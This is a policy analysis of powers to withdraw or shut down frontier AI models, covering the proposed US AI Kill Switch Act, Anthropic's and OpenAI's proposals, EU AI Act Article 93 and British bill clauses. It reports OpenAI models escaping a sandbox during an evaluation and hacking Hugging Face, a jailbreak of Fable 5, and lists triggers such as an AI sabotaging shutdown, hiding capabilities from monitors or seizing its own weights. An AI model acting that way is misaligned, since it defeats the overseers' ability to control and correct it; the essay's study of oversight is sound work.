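Defenders of voluntary arrangements can point to a fair amount of cooperation. Early in 2026 the Commerce Department announced agreements with frontier developers that let CAISI, its testing office, examine models before release. Anthropic kept Mythos from the public on its own initiative. In July OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks in response. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that, under the accord, the six companies will hire outside auditors by 31 December and have set January dates for control standards and board reviews.

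Critics object that the companies control most of this. Under the accord they can apparently choose their own evaluators and need not publish the findings (TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026)). Wheeler (2026) writes in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that they remain free to define the scope of their own oversight. David Robinson, who recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, called the accord "no substitute for hard law" in ABC News' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (2026) and said new model generations now arrive within weeks. Sacks's side uses the same speed as an argument against statutes. Kahn notes that CAISI's experts do not necessarily have the security agencies' access to classified information or skills in advanced hacking.

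The more serious problem with applying these examples to withdrawal is that developers gave up fairly little in each. Testing before release delays a developer somewhat, and customers don't notice a training pause. Neither shows that a company would withdraw a model people are paying for because an official asked.

### Voluntary first, with existing law in reserve

The case for voluntary cooperation is more convincing when it rests on more than goodwill, as Sacks's does. In September, when Amodei and others proposed that developers slow down together, Sacks replied that they were free to do so and should stop asking for an antitrust waiver or an approval process in return. In *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, Constantin (2026) summarises Sacks's view that product liability and market pressure already discipline developers. Sacks was also willing to accept narrow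 standards for transparency and audits, provided the auditors were truly independent.

This gives a workable policy when combined with Frazier and Rozenshtein's case for a settled process and the White House's description of the June controls as "a last resort". Developers and agencies agree in advance on how to share information and rank jailbreaks. When a danger appears, officials ask the developer to restrict or withdraw the model and show it as much evidence as they can. If the developer refuses, officials turn to existing laws, such as export controls, and the courts can hold the company responsible for any harm that follows. Congress does not have to predict what a dangerous model will look like, and most cases are resolved without lawyers.

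Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, welcomed the June order but said the government also needs the power "to block the release of systems that pose an unacceptable national security risk". His objection is strongest where the legal tools held in reserve are weak. Liability mostly takes effect after the harm, and a law written for exports may reach the wrong users or fail in court. If officials mention these tools in every conversation, the request also becomes close to an order.

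If the policy is sound, a crisis involving a released model should go roughly as follows:

- The developer tells officials about the danger, or confirms it quickly, without waiting for a subpoena or an order.
- Given credible evidence, it restricts the model within hours or days, even at a real cost in sales.
- Officials seldom need the reserve powers, and when they do use them the restriction is narrow and short.
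- Developers go on sharing information afterwards.

The June restriction was neither narrow nor short, so it fits the first two predictions badly. Anthropic did promise to share more afterwards, but under threat of renewed controls. Defenders of voluntary cooperation can fairly answer that no agreed process existed yet. They will not be able to give that answer if a developer that has joined the framework refuses a request its own tests support.

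## The case for a statutory duty to comply

In June, officials forced two Anthropic models offline without any AI statute, so supporters of a statute mostly argue that it would add rules, not power. The export letter worked within hours, but it cut off everyone to restrict foreigners and set no standard that Anthropic could meet. Lawyers also dispute how far the law behind it applies to hosted models. Until the letter arrived, Anthropic alone had decided whether its model was safe enough to stay on sale. Supporters want a statutory duty, which the European Union already has in some form, to replace both the company's private judgment and the improvised order with a legal test, a procedure and a penalty.

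### Who wants a statute

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), they argue that AI systems that once answered questions now take actions, such as moving money or controlling transport, and that no law obliges their makers to keep a working way of stopping them. They also complain that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" in June. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, says that "Brakes are the reason cars go fast", because customers in high-stakes fields will buy from developers who can stop their agents. If he is right, developers already have a commercial reason to keep a way of stopping their systems, so his argument is better evidence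 that the duty would cost them little than that it is necessary.

Dario Amodei published his own case, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, on 10 June, two days before Anthropic received the letter. He explains that Anthropic had until then backed only transparency laws because nobody could tell what form the dangers would take, and an early law might have imposed useless paperwork while missing them. He thinks that Mythos ended the doubt about hacking risks and that biological risks may follow soon.

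Amodei now wants the United States to treat the most capable models roughly as it treats aircraft. A qualified third party would test each one for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of any model that posed unacceptable risks. He would limit this power to those four risks and protect developers against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

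*Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (Axios, 2026) reported that Anthropic's proposal went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington, and predicted accusations that the company wanted strict rules to lock in its own dominance. The accusation has some force, since a company that already runs elaborate tests could comply at less cost than a rival that does not. But the proposal would exempt developers that earn up to $500 million a year from AI and spend up to $1 billion on research, so the burden would fall mainly on Anthropic and its largest competitors.

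Alan Rozenshtein, the law professor who defended a voluntary review process with Frazier in May, was more guarded. Three days after the June order, Rozenshtein (2026) called it "a standardless export letter based on contested technical facts and personality conflicts" in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. He noted that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking skills. He argued that if Washington is going to switch frontier models on and off, Congress will have to provide meaningful standards and a defined process. That is a strong reason to prefer a statute to an improvised order, but it leaves open whether the government should have the power at all.

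### Anthropic's proposals and the question of who decides

Anthropic (2026) released its *Advanced AI Framework*, a set of options for lawmakers, with the essay. Under one option, an agency would review the safety reports that developers must publish and the evaluations that outsiders carry out. It could act if a report or evaluation was missing, if the evaluator was unqualified or biased or had too little time and access, or if the model posed a significant risk of catastrophe despite its safeguards. The agency could fine the developer, bar it from releasing further models and, in extreme cases, make it restrict a model already in use.

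The framework also lists ways to prevent abuse. Congress could require the agency to sue for each remedy, with temporary restrictions when a catastrophe is imminent, and could forbid it from acting on its own assessment of the risk.

Under that last safeguard, officials could not have relied on Amazon's findings in June, because Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and the framework rules out evaluators with a financial interest in the developer. CAISI might have qualified, since Anthropic would like a government body to become the evaluator eventually, but it would still have had to find a significant risk of catastrophe. Critics can fairly call a proposal self-serving if it would have protected its author two days later. However, the government has published little evidence about the jailbreak, and the independent finding is meant to prevent withdrawals on thin evidence. The requirement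 would do harm if the danger were real and the evaluator slow, so the scheme needs the option of temporary restrictions.

Anthropic made a more specific proposal on 15 October in a letter to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who had ordered a review of the state's AI safety laws. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky*, describes a system in which independent evaluators would send their findings to the state's attorney general, who could ask a court to pause any model that threatened a catastrophe in the near future. The order could halt the model's release, its further development or the developer's own use of it. Anthropic agreed that every leading developer should be able to shut its models down quickly, but warned that a law covering only shutdowns could give false comfort. It preferred narrower steps, such as turning off one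 AI agent or cutting off one customer.

OpenAI wrote to Newsom five days later, supporting shutdown controls but not court orders to block risky models. Its federal proposal in June had likewise relied on an evaluator with no power to block a release (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). The two companies therefore agree that developers should be able to shut down their models, but disagree about whether anyone else may order them to do so.

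### The AI Kill Switch Act, clause by clause

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), proposed by Lieu and Moran, would give that power to the secretary of homeland security, who would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The text that Lieu's office posted is dated 13 July, ten days before he introduced the bill.

A company falls under the Act if it operates an AI system trained with more than $100 million worth of computing at American cloud prices, offers that system to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Cloud companies that resell a developer's model could also qualify, because the definition covers whoever operates the system. A developer that only publishes open weights probably would not, because it doesn't host the system.

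The revenue condition could exclude new models. The $500 million must come "from such technology", which could mean one particular system or all of a company's large systems together. On the first reading, a new model would fall outside the Act until at least the following January, and officials tend to worry most about new models. Fable 5, for example, earned nothing in 2025 because Anthropic released it in June 2026. On the second reading, Anthropic would almost certainly have qualified. The secretary must update the definitions by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year afterwards, and could settle the point then.

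The Act would require covered companies to keep the technical ability to stop the model from running, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. In writing the rule, the secretary must also consider requiring milder measures that match the risk, including slowing the model, disabling one capability, or moving customers to a backup or an earlier version. This part of the bill largely addresses Anthropic's worry about laws that provide only for a shutdown. Moving customers to an earlier version also resembles the eventual repair of Fable 5, which passes blocked requests to an older model.

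The secretary can issue an order only after determining, in consultation with the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, that a "covered incident" has occurred. Nothing that happens during red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail, in a controlled environment) or other structured testing counts. Outside testing, any of these would qualify:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with it
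- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights

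Only the clause on deaths and damage requires anyone to have suffered harm. The concealment clause is so broad that a coding agent that hid a shortcut from a monitoring program would meet its literal terms, so a secretary who wanted to issue an order could probably find an incident to justify it. The main protection is that the order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident.

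Once an order arrives, the company must preserve the model's weights and operating records, warn users as far as practicable and confirm that it has complied. The department then verifies compliance, by inspection if necessary, and the secretary reports to Congress. The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force in the meantime. If the secretary does not decide within five days, the request counts as refused. The company also has 60 days from the order's issue to ask the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia Circuit to review it. Appeals courts can generally suspend an agency's order while they consider it, though the Act does not mention this power.

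If these rules had applied on 12 June, Anthropic would have had an answer from the secretary by 19 June at the latest, eleven days before the Commerce Department lifted its controls. But the answer could have been no. The Act has no procedure for ending an order once the developer has repaired the model, and it does not require the secretary to show the company any evidence. It also includes no liability shield for companies that obey and does not address the free-speech objections to a forced withdrawal.

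### Would it have covered June and July?

Lieu's office claims that the bill "addresses the problems caused by these two recent incidents", meaning the jailbreak of Fable 5 in June and the hacking of Hugging Face in July. The bill's text only partly supports this claim.

When Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards in June, nobody interfered with a shutdown, the model hid nothing from a monitor, and neither side reported deaths or economic damage. The model was doing what its user asked, whereas the Act's examples describe systems acting against the people in charge of them, though an official could still try the loss-of-control clause by arguing that a model tricked into writing attack code is pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. Amazon's work would also probably count as structured testing. The secretary almost certainly could not have ordered Anthropic to withdraw Fable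 5. The fear in Lutnick's letter that foreign military intelligence might obtain the models would not have qualified either.

The Act might have applied if criminals had used the same jailbreak to do $100 million of damage, but officials would have had to wait for the damage. Some of the bill's supporters seem to have missed this. Brad Carson, who heads the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, praised the bill for letting the government act when a system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". The words "credible risk" appear in the part about what companies must be able to do, but the clause on orders requires an incident that has already occurred. The group's own plan (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) would let the government intervene against an imminent threat, subject to prompt review by a court. Lieu and Moran could close much of the gap by extending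 the clause to incidents that are about to occur, but officials would then be acting on a prediction, as they were in June.

The July case looks closer to what the sponsors had in mind. Hugging Face reported in mid-July that an autonomous agent had breached its systems. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*. They were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. Lieu's office says the system escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it during tests. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* quotes OpenAI as saying that the incident "occurred during an internal evaluation" which prompted the models to carry out advanced attacks.

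OpenAI could use that explanation to resist an order, because the Act excludes structured testing. The government could reply that the test effectively ended once the models were inside another company's systems. The definition of red-teaming supports the government, since it requires a controlled environment, but the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the Act does not define. OpenAI could add that it had told the models to hack, so only the target was unintended.

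Even if the government won that argument, the Act would apply only to systems that a company offers to others. OpenAI had given GPT-5.6 to selected partners in June, but nobody outside the company could use the stronger model, so an order might have missed the more dangerous of the two. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) points to both the testing exclusion and the unreleased model as problems. Under the system Anthropic proposed to Newsom, a court could also halt a model's use inside the company.

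The dates explain some of the mismatch. The print Lieu posted is eight days older than OpenAI's announcement, so its drafters could not have had OpenAI's account of the breach. The sponsors kept the testing exclusion when they introduced the bill two days after the announcement.

### What refusing an order would cost

A company that breaks the Act's standing rules, such as the duty to keep the ability to shut a model down, would face a fine of up to $2 million a day. The maximum fine for defying an order is $20 million a day. If withdrawing a model costs a company all the revenue from it, and refusing costs the maximum fine, refusing is cheaper once the model earns more than $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion a year.

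The real threshold is higher, because a company that withdraws a model saves the cost of running it and can keep some customers on an older one. Its daily loss is roughly R × m × s, where R is the model's daily revenue, m is the share of revenue left after running costs, and s is the share of revenue lost when the model is withdrawn. The fine alone no longer deters refusal when this loss exceeds $20 million.

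| Assumptions | Daily revenue above which refusal pays | The same, per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All revenue disappears, no running costs saved | $20 million | $7.3 billion |
| All revenue disappears, running costs are half of revenue | $40 million | $14.6 billion |
| Half of revenue disappears, running costs are half of revenue | $80 million | $29.2 billion |

A company that only just falls under the Act, with annual revenue of $500 million, earns less than $1.4 million a day, so the maximum fine would be almost 15 times its daily revenue. The fine would deter the largest developers much less. OpenAI put its annualised revenue at more than $20 billion at the end of 2025, or about $55 million a day across all its products. Under the table's middle assumptions, a company of that size would lose more by withdrawing everything than by paying the fine, but less if it could move half its business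 to an older model.

These thresholds also apply only if the company expects to pay the maximum. The department can impose a fine only after notice and a hearing, and must take good faith into account. A company that expects to pay half the maximum would find refusal worthwhile at half the revenue. A fine tied to revenue would avoid the problem. Anthropic's framework proposes penalties that rise with global annual revenue, though for offences such as failing to test a model or report an incident. A daily fine of about 0.27% of annual revenue for defying an order would equal a day's revenue at a company of any size.

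For the largest companies, the Attorney General's civil action is a stronger deterrent than the $20 million fine. If the secretary believes that a company has violated the Act, or is about to, the Attorney General can ask a federal district court for "appropriate relief", which would ordinarily include an injunction. A company that ignores an injunction is in contempt of court. The judge can then impose increasing fines until it obeys and, in an extreme case, jail the executives responsible. The $20 million fine therefore has to deter refusal only until a judge rules, which in an emergency could take a day or two.

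The lawsuit would also give the company a hearing before someone outside the executive branch. A developer that thought the order baseless and could afford a few days of fines might refuse and make its case in court. In June, Anthropic obeyed under threat of criminal penalties, which the Kill Switch Act does not include.

### State laws and the bill's prospects

Three states have passed laws on frontier developers, and all three deal mainly with information. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers to publish their safety frameworks. It also protects whistleblowers and has civil penalties that the attorney general enforces, according to the Governor of California (2025). According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, developers must report a critical incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent threat. New York's RAISE Act, which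 takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires published frameworks and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027 as well and adds annual independent audits from 2028.

SB 53 gives no official the power to order a withdrawal, and published summaries of the New York and Illinois laws describe no such power. An attorney general enforcing these duties would be punishing a missing document or a late report, however dangerous the model. Stricter bills have failed. In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to keep the ability to shut a model down. Another analysis for the California State Assembly stressed that an early draft of SB 53 addressed shutdown ability only as something to disclose. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that, across the states, the bills that became law were the modest ones that mirrored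 what companies already did.

Newsom has since moved towards the idea he vetoed. His order of September 2026 revived the kill switch, according to *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026). On 18 November a panel he had convened recommended letting state officials order an immediate emergency shutdown. The power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong, according to *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (Johnson, 2026). In effect, California would try persuasion first and keep an order in reserve, as defenders of voluntary cooperation suggest, but with a power written for the purpose. Officials would make the decision, rather than a court as Anthropic had asked. Xavier Becerra, who succeeds Newsom in January, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations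 Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (Newsroom America, 2026).

Congress could override some state rules. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a separate bipartisan bill, would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Shutdown orders are not on that list, and a November outline from Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two authors, would let states keep more protective laws. Lieu has said he would reject a federal standard that bars states from requiring more than it does.

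In late November the AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected as their caucus chair, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. The committee and both chambers have little time to act, and the bill will lapse if they do not finish. Lieu could reintroduce it in the new House, where Democrats will set the agenda, but the Senate would still have to pass it and President Trump would have to sign it. His September accord leaves the checking to the companies.

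## Withdrawal powers in European Union and British law

The European Union already has the kind of statutory power that Lieu and Moran want Congress to create. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, the European Commission can require a developer to withdraw a general-purpose AI model from the European market. General-purpose models, such as Claude, GPT and Gemini, can do a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build them into their own products. The Commission, the EU's executive, exercises this power through its AI Office and does not share it with national regulators.

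Britain has no equivalent of the European Union's withdrawal powers. A cyber security bill that reached its last stages in Parliament this autumn would let ministers tell a hospital or a power company to stop using a model. Some MPs and peers have tried to add a power to shut down AI systems.

### A request with a fine attached

Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission "request" three kinds of measure from a provider, meaning a developer that puts a model on the market. It can ask the provider to meet the Act's basic duties, such as documenting the model. It can ask the provider to reduce a systemic risk if the AI Office's own evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about one. A systemic risk is roughly a large-scale danger to health, safety, public security or society from the most capable models. The Commission can also ask the provider to restrict the model's availability,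 withdraw it or recall it.

The article sets no separate condition for withdrawal, only the general test that a measure be "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, this would let the Commission demand a withdrawal without evaluating the model. That reading would probably fail in court, because EU law also requires the Commission to give reasons and act proportionately. In practice, the Commission would want to wait until an evaluation had shown a serious risk or the provider had failed to make smaller repairs.

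A case would normally go through these steps:

1. The AI Office gathers evidence. It can demand documents and, if those are not enough, test the model itself. A panel of independent scientists can prompt an investigation by sending the office a formal alert.
2. The AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider before the Commission requests anything. This step is optional.
3. The provider may offer commitments. If its model carries systemic risk and it offers to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the offer binding by a formal decision and close the case.
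4. Otherwise the Commission makes its request. It must state its grounds and normally give the provider at least ten working days to respond beforehand. In an emergency it can act first and hear the provider afterwards.
5. If the provider intentionally or negligently fails to comply, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Because of that fine, an Article 93 request is in substance a withdrawal order, whereas a provider could safely refuse a request made in a phone call from a Commission official. The structured dialogue falls between the two. The provider need not agree to anything during it, but both sides know what the Commission can do next. The calls to Anthropic on 12 June were somewhat similar, except that no law set out what evidence the officials needed or when Anthropic would get a hearing.

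The third step turns a voluntary commitment into a legal duty, which none of the American texts can do. However, the AI Act does not list breaking such a commitment among the offences that can lead to a fine, whereas the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, does. The Commission might therefore have to reopen the case and make a request before it could fine a provider. Providers still have a reason to offer commitments, because the Commission must take them into account when it sets a fine.

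The maximum fine, 3% of annual turnover, equals about eleven days' turnover. If a withdrawal would cost a provider a share *s* of its total turnover, the lost sales exceed the maximum fine after roughly 11/*s* days. A company that makes a fifth of its sales in the EU, and half of those from the model in question, would lose a tenth of its turnover, so its lost sales would exceed the fine after about 110 days. The fine is therefore a good deterrent against refusing a short withdrawal but a weaker one against refusing a permanent withdrawal. Unlike the proposed AI Kill Switch Act, the EU's AI Act has no daily penalty for continued refusal, though the Commission could presumably open a second case. Google earns most of its money from advertising, so 3% of its turnover would probably far exceed what any one model brings in from Europe.

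EU law also distinguishes withdrawing a product, which means stopping its supply, from recalling it, which means getting it back from people who already have it or disabling it for them. The difference hardly matters for a hosted model, but the developer of an open-weight model could withdraw it but not recall it.

A provider can ask the EU's General Court to annul the Commission's measure and to suspend it in the meantime, but suspension is not automatic. EU judges can also cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

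### In force since August 2026

The Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission's powers to enforce them, including Article 93 and fines, began a year later. Those powers were still seven weeks from taking effect when the Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic in June. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, but Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are too new to qualify for that delay.

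In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant mainly to postpone the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI such as hiring and credit scoring. The proposal did not change Article 93 or its starting date. No model appears to have been withdrawn under the article in its first four months, which is too short a period to show much about how it works in practice. Most of what is known about it therefore comes from its text.

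On paper, the Act's withdrawal power would have suited the June case fairly well. The Act's preamble lists offensive hacking abilities among the systemic risks, so a jailbreak that released them could justify action. A European withdrawal would have covered only the EU market, so Anthropic would not have needed to check anyone's nationality. Lutnick's stated fear about foreign military intelligence would have been harder to address under the Act, which leaves national security to the member states.

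### Britain: orders to the customer

The British government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill updates 2018 regulations that cover essential services such as energy, water and health care, and extends them to data centres and larger IT suppliers. It also lets the secretary of state give directions to these bodies on national security grounds.

The House of Commons debated the bill on 16 June, four days after the American order. According to Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network/Information Systems) Bill* (2026), Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said that ministers could act if the compromise of a body's systems, or the threat of it, created a national security risk. They could then direct the body to "cease using and isolate an AI model".

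Such a direction binds the customer and requires nothing of the developer. Unlike Article 93, it therefore works on open-weight models, because a water company can delete its own copy. But it offers little protection against attackers, because telling hospitals to stop using a model does not prevent criminals from using it to break into hospital networks.

In late August the government proposed a second type of direction, aimed at risky vendors. Under the text in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), ministers could forbid a body to use a vendor's product, or make it remove or disable the product, if that use could create a risk to national security. Ministers would first have to list the bodies concerned in regulations that both Houses approve, with a faster route for urgent cases. The vendor could be based anywhere. A direction would have to be proportionate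 and give reasons, and ministers would have to consult the body and the vendor where practicable. Where national security required it, ministers could skip the reasons and the consultation and order the body to keep the direction secret, so a foreign developer might lose a British customer without learning why.

Parliament's access to these directions could also be limited. In February, a minister answered "Yes" when asked whether some part of Parliament would be able to examine even redacted directions. A letter nine days later was vaguer, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Seventh sitting) Debate* (2026). Under the approach it described, Parliament would receive copies by default, and where national security prevented that, other forms of scrutiny "could be used".

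### Alex Sobel's last-resort clause

Sobel (2026), a Labour MP, proposed a clause, *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, allowing regulations to give the secretary of state emergency powers to shut down a data centre or an AI system that a data centre uses or deploys. Eleven other MPs sponsored the clause, mostly from Labour, with two Conservatives and one member of Plaid Cymru.

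The secretary of state would need reasonable grounds to believe that an important network or information system had been compromised, that an AI system had caused or contributed to the compromise, and that it posed a "catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk means a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life. The AI system need not have acted on its own, so the clause would also cover people using it as a weapon.

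The clause requires a compromise that already exists, though the harm can still lie in the future, so Amazon's discovery of a jailbreak in June would not have met the test. Andrea Miotti, who heads ControlAI, a campaign group that backed the proposal, argued that it would help if someone were developing superintelligent AI on British soil, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. But the AI system that causes the emergency must be available to many people in Britain or to essential services, so a model still in training, which nobody outside the laboratory could use, would not qualify.

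Unlike Article 93, the clause deals with preparation. Data centre operators that train or run AI would have to install the equipment needed for a shutdown, keep a secure channel open to the government and hold regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown they could not restart until they had reported on the incident and taken steps to prevent another. Breaking these rules would be an offence. Ministers would have to explain a shutdown to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate.

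The High Court could confirm, change or cancel what ministers had imposed, and could award compensation. The clause ties this right to the powers ministers use when they suspect an offence, such as closing premises or switching off systems themselves. An operator that obeyed the original direction at once might not have this right and would then have to rely on judicial review, the ordinary way of challenging a minister's decision. The clause would therefore favour operators that resisted over those that cooperated, though this was presumably unintended.

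Narayan answered that the bill's existing directions already provided a "backstop", and agreed to meet Sobel. The answer is partly convincing, because data centres fall under the bill and ministers might be able to direct one to isolate a model that threatened its systems. It is less convincing where a model running safely in one data centre attacks someone else's network, a case that Sobel's clause covers more clearly.

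### The bill in the House of Lords

The bill went to the Lords the next day without the clause, and Lord Clement-Jones, Baroness Kidron and Baroness Harding proposed a broader version. The version in the UK Parliament list applies to AI providers as well as data centre operators, and breaking its preparation rules carries up to two years in prison. The redraft also renumbered the clause without correcting its cross-references, so the passage on the High Court refers to the wrong powers.

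Clement-Jones also proposed letting the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, set safety standards for certain frontier models and require providers to suspend any that failed. Kidron went further, proposing a clause that would require the institute to approve some AI products before anyone in Britain could use them. Peers discussed the bill in Grand Committee on 1 and 3 September. Members cannot vote there, so a proposal that the government opposes does not pass at that stage.

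In October the government moved towards oversight rather than a shutdown power. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told Parliament on 12 October that Britain could not rely on AI companies alone to judge the risks. Officials were drawing up plans for incidents in which AI agents cause serious harm, and considering how the bill could address near misses and loss of control. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the government tabled an amendment a week later to help it understand how AI cyber incidents happen, with detailed rules to follow after consultation.

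In a critical article, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) describes the amendment as much more than a reporting rule. According to Smith, ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their models or make the companies do so, and impose sanctions on those that refused. A developer could come under the bill because an energy company or data centre used its model. Smith objected that the government had introduced these powers at the last stage for substantial changes, leaving the debate on 26 October as probably the only real chance to examine them. Neither account mentions a power to make a developer withdraw a model. Combined with the August directions, though, the amendment would let ministers find a danger by inspection and then tell essential services to stop using the model.

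### How the designs compare

| | Article 93 of the AI Act | Directions in the British bill | Sobel's clause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | A measure is "necessary and appropriate" | A national security risk from a threat to a body's systems or, under the August text, from a supplier | An AI-related compromise that poses a catastrophic risk |
| Who decides | European Commission | Secretary of state | Secretary of state |
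| Who must act | The developer | The customer | The data centre operator and, in the Lords version, the AI provider |
| Time limit | None in the article; normally at least ten working days for a response first | A reasonable period, which each direction must specify | None for the shutdown; a report to Parliament within seven days |
| Appeal | EU courts | Judicial review | High Court, with possible compensation |
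| Foreign developers | Any that supply the EU market | Only through their British customers | Through data centres in Britain; the Lords version adds providers |

The Commission has the clearest authority over foreign developers. The AI Act applies to any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever its offices and servers are, and most providers from outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it. A company could leave the EU market instead of complying, but its model would still be withdrawn from that market.

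Sobel's original clause would have much less effect on an American developer. Closing a data centre near London would cut off every other business that used it, while the developer could keep serving the same model to British users from Virginia. To address this, the Lords version covers anyone who makes an AI system available to a substantial number of people in Britain. A minister could direct the developer itself, but British police probably could not arrest its executives in California.

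Britain also depends on the companies it would regulate. Smith points out that it has no domestic developer of general-purpose models, and cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that, compared with the United States, companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU. Those figures cover new releases and predate any withdrawal power, so they don't show how companies would react to a withdrawal order.

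Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons technology committee, raised another risk of dependence in the June debate. In the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), she asks how Britain would protect its public services from decisions made in another country's interest, and cites the American order on Fable 5 as proof of the danger. British users lost that model without any British minister having a say. Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, reports a similar response to the peers' campaign in September. The argument was that a power to shut down dangerous systems may be welcome, but British firms also need to rely less on foreign technology.

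## The case against giving governments a power to withdraw models

The European and British designs, like the AI Kill Switch Act, rely on officials to recognise dangerous models and leave the others alone. Sceptics expect officials to abuse such a power, and think even an honest withdrawal can do more harm than good. Their best evidence of abuse is a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon that reached a crisis in February 2026, before the June withdrawal.

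### The Pentagon's supply-chain label

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. By January 2026 their terms of use allowed offensive cyber operations but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines kill without a human decision. The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that surveillance law had not anticipated AI, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

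On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Anthropic until 5 pm on the 27th to agree. If it refused, he would label the company a supply-chain risk and bar it from military work. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, a law for compelling companies to supply the government, to obtain Claude without the restrictions. The threats treated Anthropic as both essential and a danger to national security. Amodei refused publicly on the 26th. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the label and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

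Congress created the label with foreign saboteurs in mind. Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System*, found one earlier public use, against a Swiss firm with reported Russian ties. They also pointed out that Amazon and Google sell to the Pentagon and supply the computing that Anthropic runs on. If both had obeyed Hegseth's announcement literally, a rule about military purchasing could have taken every Claude model offline for everyone. The government's lawyers later described the label's legal effect much more narrowly.

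The Pentagon's worry was serious. Emil Michael, an under secretary, wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation, and that its leaders had questioned a use that their contract allowed. Endrias and Rozenshtein thought the label unlawful but accepted that a supplier able to restrict use in wartime is a weak point. Thayer, who had also filed a court brief supporting the government, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that commanders face uncertainty when a supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. This worry is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another company, which everyone agrees it may do, but a weaker reason to forbid other companies to deal with Anthropic.

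### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures on 26 March. She found them likely unlawful because they punished Anthropic for disagreeing with the government, and noted that the company had received no notice or chance to respond (*Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*).

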